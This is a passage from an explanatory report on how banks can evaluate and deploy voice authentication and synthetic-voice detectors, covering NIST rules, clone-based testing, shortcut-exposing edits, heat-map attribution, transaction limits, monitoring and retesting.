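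Pindrop's *Request for Information (RFI) Related to Comprehensive Regulations to Uncover Suspicious Healthcare* urges US health agencies to require real-time detection of synthetic voices in insurance marketplace call centres and to encourage voice authentication in Medicare's. Pindrop sells both technologies. Pindrop executives described voice as one signal among several, together with the caller's device, in Biometric Update's *Voice's promise for replacing passwords with biometrics unique, Pindrop execs argue* (2021). They also said that the company searches calls for the voices of known fraudsters. NIST's reasons hardly apply to this use of voice matching, though a fraudster who speaks through a clone would evade it.

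Vendors promote fast verification, but shorter recordings generally give a spoofing detector less evidence. NICE's *Voice Biometric Authentication*, the documentation for a contact-centre product in controlled release, states that 0.5 to 3 seconds of ordinary speech are enough to check a caller. The detectors in the published tests usually work on about four seconds. A bank could let the verifier decide quickly and keep the detector running for the rest of the call.

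#### What a second factor adds

The case for keeping voice verification alongside another check depends on how often a thief who passes the other check would also pass the voice checks. Suppose 5% of fraudsters can get a customer's one-time code. If a fifth of them could also pass the voice checks, only 1% would get in, so even a detector that does badly on new spoofing tools would help.

But a fraudster can steal the code and the voice in one call, by pretending to be the bank, asking the customer for the code and recording their voice. Voice would then add much less protection than the multiplication suggests. It adds the most when the other factor is something a thief has to steal physically, but that is also the case where the bank needs it least.

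Whether to use voice checks also depends on what would replace them. A bank that went back to asking for a date of birth might be less safe, because many such details have leaked. NIST doesn't treat one-time codes as safe from phishing either, since an impostor can pass on a code that the customer reads out. None of the studies compares fraud rates before and after a bank removed voice checks, so this part of the argument is based on judgement.

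A bank that keeps using voice verification could follow the rules NIST set for another weak method, codes sent over the public telephone network, such as text messages. NIST classes these codes as "restricted", so an organisation that uses them must offer an unrestricted alternative, tell users about the risks, include those risks in its assessment and have a plan for moving people off the method. No other method is classed as restricted, and NIST forbids voice, but the four duties suit any check that is likely to weaken over time.

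### A review before deployment

A bank can find many of the problems described earlier before customers or fraudsters do. The steps below catch different faults, but only the limit on what voice can authorise still works against a fault that every test has missed.

#### Tests on the bank's own calls

The bank should measure false alarms on its own recordings, at the threshold it plans to use. To estimate a rate near 0.83% to within 0.2 percentage points, it needs about 8,000 calls from different customers, which a bank can easily collect. It should break the results down by phone type, line, language and accent. NIST requires one fixed threshold and a false match rate that holds for every demographic group, so a bank that followed NIST could not fix a high refusal rate for one group by adjusting that group's threshold.

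Consenting staff can enrol as customers and let the security team clone their voices to make the fakes. The team should send the clones over the same lines as real calls, so that line noise does not reveal which calls are fake. For each cloning tool, 42 clones with none accepted would support an acceptance rate below 7%. If one is accepted, the team needs 66 clones in total to support the same claim. The team should report each tool's results separately, because a pooled result can meet NIST's limit even if one tool's fakes far exceed it.

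These tests catch mismatched thresholds, poor performance on telephone audio and vulnerability to existing spoofing tools. They miss replay attacks unless the team also plays recordings of the staff over the phone, which takes almost no extra work.

#### Edits that expose shortcuts

The team can then edit the test calls, as Rubio and colleagues did, and score them again at the same threshold. Useful edits include adding half a second of silence to the clones, trimming silence from genuine calls, replacing the background noise, and running genuine calls through the noise suppression found on common phones. If added silence lets many more clones through, the bank should reject the detector unless the vendor retrains it.

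A bank can run the edits on a commercial product because they require only the detector's scores, not its parameters. The bank should make access to raw scores a condition of the contract and keep those scores hidden from callers.

#### Attribution over many calls

Edits catch only the shortcuts the team thinks of, but heat maps can suggest others. The team should average the maps over thousands of genuine and cloned calls, separately for each line type and cloning tool, and look for heavy weight on unexpected parts of the call. If a detector gives most weight to the first half-second or to sound between words, the team should run another round of edits on those parts.

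Gradient-based methods such as GATR require the vendor's parameters, but LIME and occlusion need only the model's scores. To help separate a real pattern from noise, the team can repeat the analysis with a second method and on another copy of the model trained from a different starting point. If the pattern disappears in either check, the team shouldn't act on it until an edit has confirmed it.

#### A limit on what voice alone can authorise

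If 20 of 100 attempts succeed and voice alone authorises payments up to $5,000, the bank could lose $100,000. With a limit of $200, it could lose $4,000, or at most $20,000 if a new spoofing tool succeeded every time. The limit works without an estimate of the detector's error rate, which makes it the most dependable protection in the review.

Some requests should never depend on voice, whatever their value. A thief who can change the phone number or address on an account will receive the codes and cards that the bank sends later. For much the same reason, Berisha and colleagues say detection alone is insufficient for account recovery. Requests for information need care too, because knowing a balance or a recent payment can help a fraudster convince the next employee.

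#### A rule for doubtful calls

A bank can choose its threshold based on how many calls its staff can check, instead of using the equal-error threshold. If they can check 10,000 referrals in a million calls, the bank sets the threshold so that 1% of its recorded genuine calls fall below it. It needs no fake recordings to do this. The bank can control its staff's workload this way, but the share of fakes it catches still depends on the tools used to make them. In the bell-curve model, this threshold catches 99 of 100 fakes from familiar tools but only 17 of 100 from tools as unfamiliar as those in the test with the 24.84% EER.

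Referred callers should face a check that doesn't depend on how they sound, because an agent who overrules the alarm when the voice seems natural removes the protection. A better check is a code in the bank's app. NIST no longer accepts a simple request to tap "approve", because some attackers send such requests until the customer gives in. It requires the user to transfer a code instead. If the bank has to send the code over the telephone network, NIST recommends first checking for warning signs such as a recent SIM change.

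The detector will flag some customers repeatedly because of their phone, voice or workplace, so the 8,300 false alarms may involve far fewer than 8,300 people. A bank can count alarms per customer and move customers who have several to another verification method. NIST requires agencies to offer a non-biometric alternative to everyone.

#### Monitoring

In Route Fifty's *NIST releases final digital identity guidelines after years of drafts* (2025), Ryan Galluzzo of NIST suggests that organisations ask how many people succeed, how many fail and why. For a voice line, that means tracking refusals, referrals and the results of the second check, by phone type and line.

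Such records quickly reveal changes in genuine calls. If a network operator introduces a new codec and genuine scores fall, alarms rise sharply. But the records reveal almost nothing about a new cloning tool. If 85 fakes got through per million calls instead of one, the alarm total would fall by 84, while chance alone makes a total of 8,300 vary by about 180 either way. Stable monitoring figures are therefore no evidence that the detector still catches fakes, and the bank can get that evidence only from confirmed frauds and its own test clones.

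#### Retesting

Hong and colleagues write that new synthesis designs appear monthly, while retraining a detector takes months or years. The bank can at least find gaps sooner by cloning the same staff members' voices again whenever a widely used tool appears or changes. It also needs to retest when the vendor updates the detector. iProov told NIST that the best algorithms change three or four times a week, whereas a laboratory test takes about 30 days and requires the algorithm to stay fixed. It proposed internal testing after every update, with outside auditors checking the process. iProov benefits from fewer laboratory tests, but its point about timing is sound, and a bank that repeats its own tests doesn't have to rely on the vendor or the laboratory.

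The bank should decide beforehand how it will respond to a bad test result. For example, if the detector accepts more than 7% of clones from a new tool, the bank could stop authorising anything by voice alone until a retrained detector passes the same test. Managers who wait for a bad result before deciding will be under pressure to keep the line running.

### Decisions that explanations can inform

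Explanations are most useful for finding reasons to reject a detector. If averaged heat maps highlight the silence before the first word, and editing that silence confirms that the detector relies on it, the bank has a concrete defect to show the vendor. The explanation method doesn't have to be perfect, because the edit provides the proof. Heat maps can also expose a bad dataset. If the maps for clones from one tool all highlight the last few milliseconds of each file, a developer can check the files, find that a script cut them off abruptly, and repair the training set so that the detector doesn't learn to treat the cut as a sign of fakery.

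A disputed call is harder, because it is a single recording and maps of single recordings are unstable. An investigator can still use the map to choose what to test. If it marks the background of a refused customer's call, the investigator can add ordinary background noise and score the call again. If the call then passes, this suggests that the customer's phone had suppressed the noise, and the bank can apologise and offer another method. The map should never be the reason for refusing the customer. It is least likely to help with a clone that got through, since maps may be least faithful where the detector fails.

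Investigations of this kind depend on keeping the recording. NIST tells agencies to erase biometric samples as soon as they have served their permitted purpose, so an organisation that follows this rule may have nothing left to analyse. A bank that already records calls for disputes needs to tell customers that it may analyse the recordings in this way. It also needs to protect the recordings, because they are well suited to cloning customers' voices.

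Explanations such as heat maps cannot certify that a detector is safe against attacks nobody has made yet, because they only show how it treated particular recordings. Even a detector shown to rely on real traces of synthesis, without shortcuts, could fail on a new synthesiser that doesn't leave those traces. A buyer offered heat maps as proof of security should instead ask for acceptance rates for speech from recent spoofing tools, measured over the buyer's own lines.
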